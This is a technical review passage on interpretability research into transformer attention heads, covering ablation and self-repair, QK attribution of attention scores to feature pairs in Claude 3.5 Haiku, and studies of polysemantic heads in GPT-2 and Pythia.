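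The OV circuit still works, but the attention pattern no longer contains any information about the text. A drop in performance shows that it matters where the head attends. If performance does not change, the model may not need the head, or may need only an average over the text from it.

Researchers can instead freeze the attention patterns, holding them at their normal values while changing something earlier in the model. For example, they could ablate the S-inhibition heads and freeze the name movers' patterns. If the model still gave the right answer, the S-inhibition heads would matter because of where they make the name movers attend. If it failed, they would also matter in some other way.

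But an analysis that freezes attention patterns can't explain how those patterns form. Kamath and colleagues describe this problem in Anthropic's earlier graphs of how features affect each other. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", such a graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended there. The next section covers Kamath and colleagues' solution.

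Wang and colleagues checked their whole circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it, which left 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads (described below) or the two heads that lower the correct name's logit came even closer to the full model, so the researchers added a harder test. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. Both did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole types of heads. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference, so the circuit must be missing components that the model can use.

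### Self-repair

Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching now showed large effects for heads that had contributed little before, and the researchers called eight of them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had attended more to "John". The heads that normally lower the logit of the correct name changed too, and one of them, L10H7, began to raise it.

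This self-repair is evidence that heads depend on upstream content. The text and the weights of L10H7 are the same with and without the ablation, so its output can have changed only because its input did. This argument does not apply to two of the eight backup heads, L9H0 and L9H7. They are in layer 9, and the ablated heads are in layers 9 and 10, so the ablation cannot have changed their input. If their effect on the logits grew, it must be because later MLPs or the final normalisation processed their output differently. Ablation also makes the residual stream unusual, so a head that changes roles after ablation may never do so on ordinary text.

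Self-repair can occur without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause, since it rewards a model for coping with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer on a factual question, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. The other attention layers hardly changed in their examples. Many MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit did so less, which also reduced the effect of the ablation.

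McGrath and colleagues compare two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the component. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also removes input to later components.

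Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on the kind of text used for training. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Someone who relied on ablation alone would credit this head with less than half of what it contributes directly.

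Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. In some cases the model did better without the head. So no fixed correction can recover a head's true importance from the result of an ablation.

Some of the repair doesn't involve any later head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its length. Ablating a helpful head usually makes the stream shorter, so the factor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything else in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, then

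$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.50. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. That portion of self-repair is not evidence that later heads change what they do.

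How often rescaling raises the remaining logits depends on the type of ablation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect, rescaling raised the remaining logits in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Since heads can replace each other, testing them one at a time may miss what they do together. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues (2025) instead learn an adjustable gate for each head and classify heads by whether they help, hinder or don't affect a task. In Llama 3 models, they found several small groups of heads, any one of which was enough for a task, and a head's role depended on which other heads were active.

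Another way to deal with self-repair is to stop the other heads from responding. Kamath and colleagues did this with the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At "Sally", they weakened a feature that represents the name of an aunt or uncle, but only where certain heads compute their attention scores. The model then named other aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. Freezing prevents those heads from changing where they attend, so the difference suggests that the heads had been compensating by shifting their attention. The researchers report this only in a footnote and leave a closer study to future work.

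## Explaining attention scores by the features behind them

Patching can show that a head depends on what an earlier layer wrote, but researchers must decide beforehand what to swap, and they need a second prompt that differs in the right way. QK attribution needs only one prompt and divides a single attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the destination and one at the source. A few earlier papers had calculated such contributions, one of them for heads that Wang and colleagues had picked out by hand in the Mary-and-John task. Kamath and colleagues added a systematic way to find the relevant heads, because Anthropic's existing maps of a model's computation could not explain attention.

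### What frozen attention patterns leave out

These maps, called attribution graphs, trace how a model gets from one prompt to its next word. Each node is a feature that is active on the prompt, and each edge shows how strongly one feature influences a later one. To keep these influences linear, the researchers freeze the attention patterns, so the graph has no edges for effects on attention.

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than "sad" or "visiting". The edge is also a sum over all heads, so it does not show which ones carried the name. Kamath and colleagues consider such graphs useless for many prompts, including multiple-choice questions, where the model mainly has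 to choose which answer to attend to.

### From one score to many feature pairs

The calculation starts with an SAE trained on the residual stream at the head's layer. The SAE rewrites the vector at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\, d_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $d_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is how strongly the feature is active at position $i$, $b$ is a constant bias vector, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, meaning everything the SAE fails to reproduce. Putting this into the bilinear score for both positions gives

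$$\begin{aligned}\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = {}& \sum_{a,c} f_a(i)\, f_c(j)\; d_a^{T} W_{QK}\, d_c + \sum_a f_a(i)\; d_a^{T} W_{QK}\, b \\ &+ \sum_c f_c(j)\; b^{T} W_{QK}\, d_c + b^{T} W_{QK}\, b + E_{ij}\end{aligned}$$

where $E_{ij}$ collects all the products that contain an error. The terms add up exactly to the score. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 feature pairs. The researchers sort the terms by size and look up what the features in the largest ones stand for.

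*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* points out that separate dictionaries for queries and keys could show which concepts a head uses, but not which keys matter to which queries.

An invented example shows how to read such a list. Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" has these contributions to its scores for two sources, already divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$:

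| Query side | Key side | "Sally" | "visiting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "name expected" | "person's name" | 2.0 | 0 |
| "aunt" | "name of an aunt" | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bias | "person's name" | 0.5 | 0 |
| "name expected" | Bias | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Terms with an error | | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Score | | 7.4 | 2.9 |

The largest term, 3.0, does not affect the attention pattern, because it is the same for both sources and softmax depends only on differences between scores. The same is true of any term that pairs a query-side feature with the key-side bias, if we ignore normalisation and rotary position. For the same reason, the sign of a contribution alone does not show whether a head attends to a source. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found that the scores between features in Llama 3.1-8B are negative on average in almost every layer, but the heads still attend.

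How much a contribution matters also depends on the scores of the other positions. Without the aunt pair, the difference between the scores for "Sally" and "visiting" falls from 4.5 to 3.0. If "visiting" is the only competitor, attention to "Sally" drops from 0.99 to 0.95. If thirteen words have the same score as "visiting", it drops from 0.87 to 0.61. The list for "Sally" is the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can compute lists for all the other positions, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that explain why a head did not attend elsewhere.

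In the example, errors account for 0.5 of the 4.5 difference between the two scores. If they accounted for much more, the named features would explain little of the difference. Even an exact list of features can be hard to use if the labels are poor. *Attention Feature Tables in Gemma 2 Residual Streams* ranks feature pairs for heads in one of Google's open models, and the strongest pair for one head joins "references to the Hall of Fame" with "numerical patterns or symbols". The paper reports that features labelled as product descriptions keep turning up in unrelated text, and suggests that a larger dictionary and a better labelling model might help.

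Rotary position embeddings also limit what feature pairs can explain. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back. Before the rotation, their queries and keys barely vary from token to token, so the rotation causes most of the variation in their scores. For such a head, the feature pairs would be similar at every source token and could not explain why the head attends to one more than the others.

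### Crediting individual heads

A feature pair explains why a head attends somewhere, but a model has many heads, and most of them have nothing to do with a given prediction. To find those that do, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which divide an edge of the graph among the heads that carry it. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

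$$\text{loading}_h = f_s(j)\, f_t(i)\, \left(d_t^{T}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\right) A^{h}_{ij}$$

The part in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the head's attention from $i$ to $j$. If both features have an activation of 1, a head with 0.2 in brackets and an attention weight of 0.90 gets a loading of 0.18, while a head with 0.6 in brackets and an attention weight of 0.05 gets only 0.03, even though its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature more strongly.

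Summing the loadings over all heads in the layer gives the part of the edge that passes through attention. The rest passes through the MLP or stays in the residual stream.

The formula only works between neighbouring layers. If two features are several layers apart, information can travel between them through chains of heads. A gap of five layers in a model with twelve heads per layer allows $13^5$ routes, or about 370,000, since each layer offers twelve heads and the option of skipping them all. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the stream at every layer and computing edges only from one layer to the next. They also tried multi-token transcoders, a trained substitute for attention layers, but the errors built up from layer to layer. With SAEs, however, one feature's effect on another through an MLP is no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for that prompt.

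Even with loadings, many heads can contribute to one edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses a similar score and gives an example in which an ordinary model needed more than forty heads to account for 80% of the total, while a model trained further to make its attention sparse needed five. Over ten graphs, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to reach 90%.

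### Aunt Sally

The model predicts "Sally" through the two steps of induction described earlier. For the heads at the second "Aunt" that copy the name, Kamath and colleagues found that the largest contributions to the attention scores reflect two heuristics. One favours names of any kind, and the other favours names of aunts and uncles. The experiment from the previous section tested the second heuristic by weakening the "name of aunt or uncle" feature. It left the heads' values unchanged, so the name was still available to copy, but the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names of aunts instead.

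The minimal induction head of a two-layer model matches only on the preceding token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for the kind of name also contributes, and without that feature the model does not repeat the name on this prompt.

The heads that write "the last token was Aunt" at "Sally" also respond to content. Their scores come mostly from pairing "first name" features at the destination with source features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." In a text with several titled names, every title would match, so these features alone could not determine which one the heads attend to. The heads should attend to the nearest title, so position probably contributes too, but Kamath and colleagues left this question open.

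A longer version of the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". "Mary" features at the destination pair with "token after Mary" features at the source, and "name of aunt or uncle" features pair with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. A single direction on each side can't explain this pattern, because two strong matching pairs would then force at least one strong cross term, by the same arithmetic as in the "keep … in bay" error. Kamath and colleagues also saw smaller contributions, including one from the query-side bias that increases these heads' attention to names in general.

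The features that a head matches can also represent sound. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a poem in which one line ends in "dream" and another in "gleam". From the last part of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". The strongest feature pair consists of a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. It differs from a head that matches identical tokens only in its QK circuit.

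### Opposites in French

Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, and Anthropic's researchers suspected that some attention heads turn a meaning into its opposite. They could not confirm this or explain why such heads would be active in this prompt but not every time "petit" occurs.

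Head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carries these edges. Kamath and colleagues then inhibited "opposite" features on the query side. The model became much less likely to output "grand" and began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, whose embedding contains nothing about opposites. Earlier layers must therefore have added the "opposite" features at that position, using information from "contraire". Without those features, the model still has access to "petit" and repeats its meaning. The intervention shows that the features are needed for the switch to "grand", but it does not show that the OV circuits of these heads do the inverting.

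### Checking whether a statement fits

When asked to answer yes or no, Haiku says "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by working out that bananas are yellow and then comparing that with the colour in the question.

Working backwards from the two answers led to a feature for "plausible properties of things" in the yellow version and one for "discordant statements" in the red version. Both features got strong input from features at "banana". This was puzzling because the two prompts are identical up to that word, so the model has exactly the same vectors there in both. The difference was that the concordance heads carried the information in the yellow version, while the discordance heads carried it in the red version.

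QK attribution explains the switch. The contributions to the scores from the colour word to "banana" have these signs:

| Query side | Key side | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | "banana" | Positive | Negative |
| "red" | "banana" | Negative | Positive |

If the two words fit together, the concordance heads attend to "banana" and output a signal that the property is plausible. If the words don't fit, the discordance heads attend to it and output a signal that the statement is discordant.

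To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and changed only the query-side input to both groups, weakening one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate intervention strengths. Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. They speculate that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it, but they did not identify what each head checks.

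The colour word differs between the two prompts, so the banana case could depend on little more than a pair of tokens. An arithmetic example depends more clearly on context. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". The same heads attend from "23" to the second number, and their scores depend on a query-side feature for numbers that are five apart. The token "23" alone could not activate this feature, which requires both 18 and 23. The feature pairs with the one for "5" or "6" at the second number, with opposite signs in the two groups of heads.

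The weights provide some support that does not depend on SAE features. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads, as we would expect if concordance heads respond to similar vectors and discordance heads to dissimilar ones. Kamath and colleagues still call their conclusion preliminary because they don't know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

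### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues found a related mechanism in a middle-layer head of the same model. On ordinary text, this head attends mainly between places, and sometimes people and teams, but the pairings are unexpected. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi and not to Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in a list.

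The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each name five cities and claim that all five are in one country, though one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. If the head ignored the relation between cities and countries, the foreign city would get the most attention in only about a fifth of the sentences.

To see how the head does this, they compared its queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key:

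| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| A country's query and the keys of its own cities | −0.47 |
| A country's query and the keys of cities elsewhere | +0.01 |
| A country and its own cities in the residual stream | +0.17 |

In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities point in slightly similar directions. The head's query and key matrices reverse this relation, so the head lowers the scores of cities that belong to the country. Nothing in the second row suggests that it also raises the foreign city's score for being foreign. Luger and colleagues therefore call the behaviour same-set suppression. Because softmax compares the scores, lowering some of them shifts attention to the foreign city. If four cities score −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention among the five.

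Head L1H5 in GPT-2 has a narrower form of suppression. According to *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, it attends from a token to different tokens in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and suppresses attention only to identical tokens, including the token itself.

The researchers are cautious about how much of the attention head they have explained. Some of the texts that activate it most have nothing to do with places, and others mention places from only one region, with no odd one out. They also studied one destination and one source at a time, so they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B", which depends on competition among sources.

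### How the word "a" came to be about Zambia

In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. QK attribution showed that the strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a", which explains the attention even though nothing about the token "a" itself would.

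Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. Because "a" comes earlier in the text, its key stayed the same, and only the query changed.

| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka (the capital of Zambia) | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The drop from 0.87 to 0.08 overstates the effect of belonging to the same set. Replacing Ivory Coast with a typical third country already lowers the attention to 0.27, so something specific to Ivory Coast must account for much of the original value. The fairer comparison is between 0.27 and about 0.1, and the difference is still in the expected direction. However, the foreign place is the destination here instead of the source, as it was in the test sentences.

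The Zambian feature at "a" came from an earlier head. The only earlier word linked to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that attend from "a" to this word and found one whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head's key reads. This is key composition, as in an induction head, except that the earlier head moves information about the text's topic rather than about the previous token. The evidence for the earlier head's role is its attention and weights. Removing its output at "a" and measuring the later head's attention would be a more direct test.

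### A broader test of feature pairs

These cases come from a handful of prompts in one model, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to interpret. Liu and Deng tested many more features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Because $d_a^{T} W_{QK}\, d_c$ depends only on the weights, they could calculate it for every pair of features without running the model on any text.

For each head, they applied softmax to these scores as if all features were competing for attention. They call a feature a query specialist if its ten best-matching key features get more than 95% of its simulated attention. They call a feature a key hub if it gets, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention of the ten features that attend to it most. Most features with either role have it in only a few heads.

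Liu and Deng then removed these features from the residual stream one at a time, each on the text where it is most active, and measured how much the relevant head's attention changed. For comparison, they removed another feature of similar size that was active at the same position. The median effect of removing query specialists was 43 to 2,161 times as large as in the comparison, depending on the model and layer, and that of removing key hubs was 9 to 37 times as large.

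The weights can therefore identify features that change where the next layer attends. The ratios don't show how much these features change attention on ordinary text, because each test used the most favourable text for the feature and a ratio can be huge when the comparison feature has almost no effect.

### Why one direction per feature is not enough

QK attribution takes its features from an SAE that learned to reproduce the residual stream, and nothing guarantees that these are the best units for describing attention. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to learn units from the attention patterns themselves. Their method, QK diagonalisation, trains one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number:

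$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_{m} g_m(q_i)\, h_m(k_j)$$

Here $g_m$ and $h_m$ are the activations of the $m$-th query and key features. Softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern, and training brings this pattern close to the head's real one while keeping few features active. If this worked, each feature would be a complete small rule of the form "from this kind of token, attend to that kind". Each feature in this version is rank-one, meaning it uses one direction for the query and one for the key.

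This is useful only if few features are active. A head of width 64 computes its score as a sum of 64 products, one for each entry of the query and key, so a description with 64 active terms would be no simpler. Jermyn and colleagues aimed for a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less with far fewer than 64 active features, and had trouble reaching that target.

It failed in an odd way. In almost every variant, roughly a thousand features for different kinds of induction accounted for nearly all of the attention scores, however many features the researchers added. When they trained on one head, most of the remaining features were never active. When they trained on all the heads of a layer together, about half of the remaining features raised scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled. The induction features were often easy to interpret. Some matched surnames, and others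 matched compass directions or syllables in words that start with C or K.

The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of rank-one features may be unable to reproduce how attention patterns form, and turned to features with several dimensions on each side. They could not rule out a problem with the training and ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

### Measuring how many dimensions a match needs

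More recent evidence from other models supports the idea that some matches need several dimensions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) used no SAE at all. They choose a property, such as "belongs to the category in question", and average the product of query and key over pairs that match in this property and over pairs that don't. The difference is

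$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^{T} \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,k^{T} \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

If everything else is the same on average in both groups, $\Delta C$ contains only the interaction due to the chosen property. Its singular value decomposition gives the query and key directions that encode the property, and the number of large singular values indicates how many dimensions the property occupies.

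They applied this to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. One task used lists of fruits, animals, vehicles and other items, in which certain heads attend to the items in a requested category. In another, the model was given a description of which object was in which box and had to say where one of the objects was. A head can find the right box by the object's place in the order or by the object's identity.

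| Property | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| One category, such as fruits | 1 |
| Place in the order | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Identity of the object | Usually 9 or 10 |

Lee and colleagues confirmed the role of these directions by swapping the corresponding parts of two keys. For the boxes, swapping either the order part or the identity part moved some of the attention from the correct box to another one, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. For the categories, the swap also moved attention, but not all of it, so those heads must also read something else.

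Because the score is linear in the query, the researchers could also split it into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. In their example, a noticeable share of the score was unexplained. The split showed small mistakes that would be hard to see after softmax, such as an order part that partly favoured the wrong box.

The method only finds properties that someone has thought of, whereas an SAE supplies candidates without anyone specifying them first. The method can also give wrong answers if a head has too few dimensions for the properties it has to match. Lee and colleagues trained small heads on a task with two known properties, and the method found the correct number of dimensions for both as long as the head had room for them. When the two properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the estimates were wrong.

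## Heads with several unrelated roles

A polysemantic head has two or more unrelated roles, such as copying a digit in one text and completing a web address in another. By contrast, a head that finds the right box by its place in the order and by the object inside it uses two sets of directions for one job. If most heads are polysemantic, a label based on a single task can be correct and still leave out most of what the head does.

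### What counts as a separate role

To call a head polysemantic, researchers need to show that each of its roles matters to the model's output, meaning that interfering with the head on the relevant texts makes the prediction worse. They also need to show that no single description covers all the roles. For example, a name mover that copies "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in the next has only one role, even though its attention patterns differ. A single description would have to be precise enough to predict where the head attends on a new text, which rules out "moves information from earlier tokens" because that fits every head.

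Many results meet the first requirement but not the second. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mean-ablating heads important for translation also made models worse at judging whether sentences are acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions. Ablating these heads harmed multiple-choice performance more than ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers. The paper suggests that these heads carry out a computation that all the tasks reuse, which would be one role. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) describes heads that help with several relations between words, across different languages and grammatical phenomena, and also suggests that what they write has a common component. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablation shows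 that a head is important but not which function it serves.

### Different behaviour at the same token

One of the first clear candidates was L1H4, a head in the second layer of a small transformer with four layers and no MLPs. Researchers had noticed that it acted as a rough previous-token head in one part of a prompt and as an induction head in another. In 2023, they examined it on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mix of web text and code. This gave them about 5 million attention rows, each containing all the head's weights from one destination. They attributed a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of its weight.

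The head most commonly attended to a few of the preceding tokens. The next most common rows were inactive ones, in which the head attended to the markers for the start and end of a text, and ones that fit none of the definitions. Many of these unclassified rows showed a consistent behaviour that the researchers had not defined in advance. In a very common example, the head attended from a line break with some indentation to an earlier line break with a larger indentation.

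The destination token did not determine the pattern. For example, the head sometimes divided its attention between preceding tokens and the token that induction would select when the destination was a line break followed by three spaces, which is a single token in the model's vocabulary. About 87% of the rows from this token fit no definition, and the researchers believe that in most of those the head attended to a larger indentation.

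The rest of the text must therefore cause the difference. It may change what the first layer writes at the destination, which changes the query. Alternatively, the query may stay the same while the available sources change. For example, a head that gives larger indentations a high score and the previous token a moderate one would attend to the previous token whenever the text contains no larger indentation. The classification does not distinguish between these explanations.

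To test whether the behaviours matter, the researchers wrote prompts with an obvious next token for three of them, modelled on code in the training data. They then replaced L1H4's attention pattern at one destination with a pattern that attends only to the start marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, normal | Correct top prediction, ablated | Mean probability of correct token, normal | Mean probability of correct token, ablated |
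|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Larger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Previous token | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The effect of replacing the pattern depended on the position. On the induction prompts, replacing it at any other position lowered the probability of the correct token by less than 5 percentage points. In the previous-token experiment, the probability of the correct token fell by more than half. Counting only correct predictions understates this effect, since the model still got 40 of the 50 prompts right.

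Each of the three behaviours can therefore matter to the output. They are hard to cover with a single description, because the head selects a source by what came before that source in one case, by indentation in another and by nearness in the third. However, the prompts come from templates designed to bring out each behaviour, so the results do not show how often the head matters in these ways on ordinary text. The researchers also made little progress in explaining how the head's weights produce the three patterns, so the patterns may still share a mechanism. They believe that training favours such heads because using one head for many purposes saves parameters.

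### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

L1H4 is one head in a tiny model. To estimate how common such heads are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE for each layer on the weighted sums of values from its twelve heads, joined end to end into one vector of 768 numbers. Each feature direction $d_i$ therefore has twelve blocks of 64 numbers, one for each head. The relative length of a block indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

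$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the block of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$. If all twelve heads contributed equally to a feature, each would score 1/12, or about 0.08. For every head, the researchers took the ten features with the highest scores and looked at the texts that activate them.

In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related, so these heads may have a single role. They include familiar heads such as the previous-token head L4H11, the induction head L6H9 and the name mover L9H9, as well as L8H1, which copies prepositions. The other 130 heads, about 90% of the total, had features that seemed to belong to at least two different tasks.

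Kissane and colleagues warn that ten features per head are too few to prove that a head has a single role. Their ranking also only approximately measures what a head writes, and a head's most prominent role may fill the list and hide the others. A list of related features is therefore only weak evidence for a single role, although unrelated features are evidence against one. If missed roles were the only source of error, the true share of polysemantic heads would be higher than 90%.

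Other errors could mean that the true share of polysemantic heads is lower than the estimate. The person reading the features may miss a more abstract theme that they share, or the SAE may have learned a misleading feature. For example, all ten features of L5H10 respond to the topic of a text and promote words related to it. The researchers counted this head as polysemantic because some of the topics are unrelated, though they say "context head" could also be a reasonable description. Another eight heads had only one or two features that didn't fit with the rest. Counting those eight as single-role heads would reduce the estimate to 85%, but it is less clear how many heads resemble L5H10.

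The survey also describes what heads write without testing whether predictions depend on it. Kissane and colleagues made that test for L10H2, using no SAE. The features of this head suggested two roles:

- It copies digits from earlier in the text. After "Image 2/8", for instance, it promotes "8" when the text reaches "Image 5/".
- It promotes plausible next characters in a web address, such as those that follow "pic.twitter.com/".

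The researchers built a synthetic dataset for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. For both tasks, removing L10H2 increased the model's loss more than removing any other head in the layer. The head therefore matters for both, and the tasks look unrelated because one depends on a particular earlier digit and the other does not. But web addresses of this kind often contain digits, so a general tendency to promote digits could explain part of both results. Results for one head also provide little evidence about the other 129.

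A separate check suggests that the features reflect real differences between heads. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but L5H1's features mostly respond when at least two preceding tokens match an earlier passage. Kissane and colleagues took such passages from the training data and changed a token so that only one preceding token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the token that induction would select fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. The label "induction head" is therefore too coarse to predict what either head does.

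### A head for succession and acronyms

Evidence from ordinary text suggests that more than one role of a head in a larger model affects predictions. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They found these heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

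To identify successor heads, the researchers pass each token's embedding through the first MLP and a head's OV matrix, then convert the result into logits. The head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of the tokens in eight series, including numbers, months and letters. The test measures only what the head would write if it attended to these tokens, so it does not show what else the head does.

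The researchers therefore took 128 random passages of 512 tokens each from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They looked at L12H0, the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B. At every position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the final logits with its average and measured whether the model got worse at predicting the next token. They then sorted the cases in which the head had helped:

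| Behaviour | How the researchers recognised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | The next token is the successor of one of the five most-attended tokens | "14- and" → "15" |
| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token | "access points (" → "AP" |
| Copying | The next token is one of the five most-attended tokens | A word that occurred earlier |
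| Greater-than | The next token comes later in a series than one of the five most-attended tokens, but is not its direct successor | "first" → "third" |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. Acronyms, copying and greater-than cases together accounted for about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fit none of these four categories.

The four categories are not necessarily unrelated roles. The greater-than cases look like imprecise succession, and Gould and colleagues found that the head's OV circuit generally favours later items in a series over earlier ones. Acronyms are the exception, because they require the head to promote a word's first letter, which involves no ordered series. In five random examples where L12H0 was the most helpful head in the model, two of the correct answers were acronyms. These examples are better evidence than prompts written to display a behaviour,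 but the sorting rules use only attention and the correct token, so an acronym could meet the rule by coincidence when the head helped for another reason.

### Years, split words and line breaks

An early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the most clearly separated roles found so far. Anthropic's researchers first knew it as a line-width head. It attends from a line break to the previous one and, together with character-counting heads in the layer below, computes the line's length. When Luger and colleagues looked at its attention on a wide range of texts, they found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, and the head attends from "776" back to "1" in "1776". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Most of the examples they examined fit one of these three behaviours.

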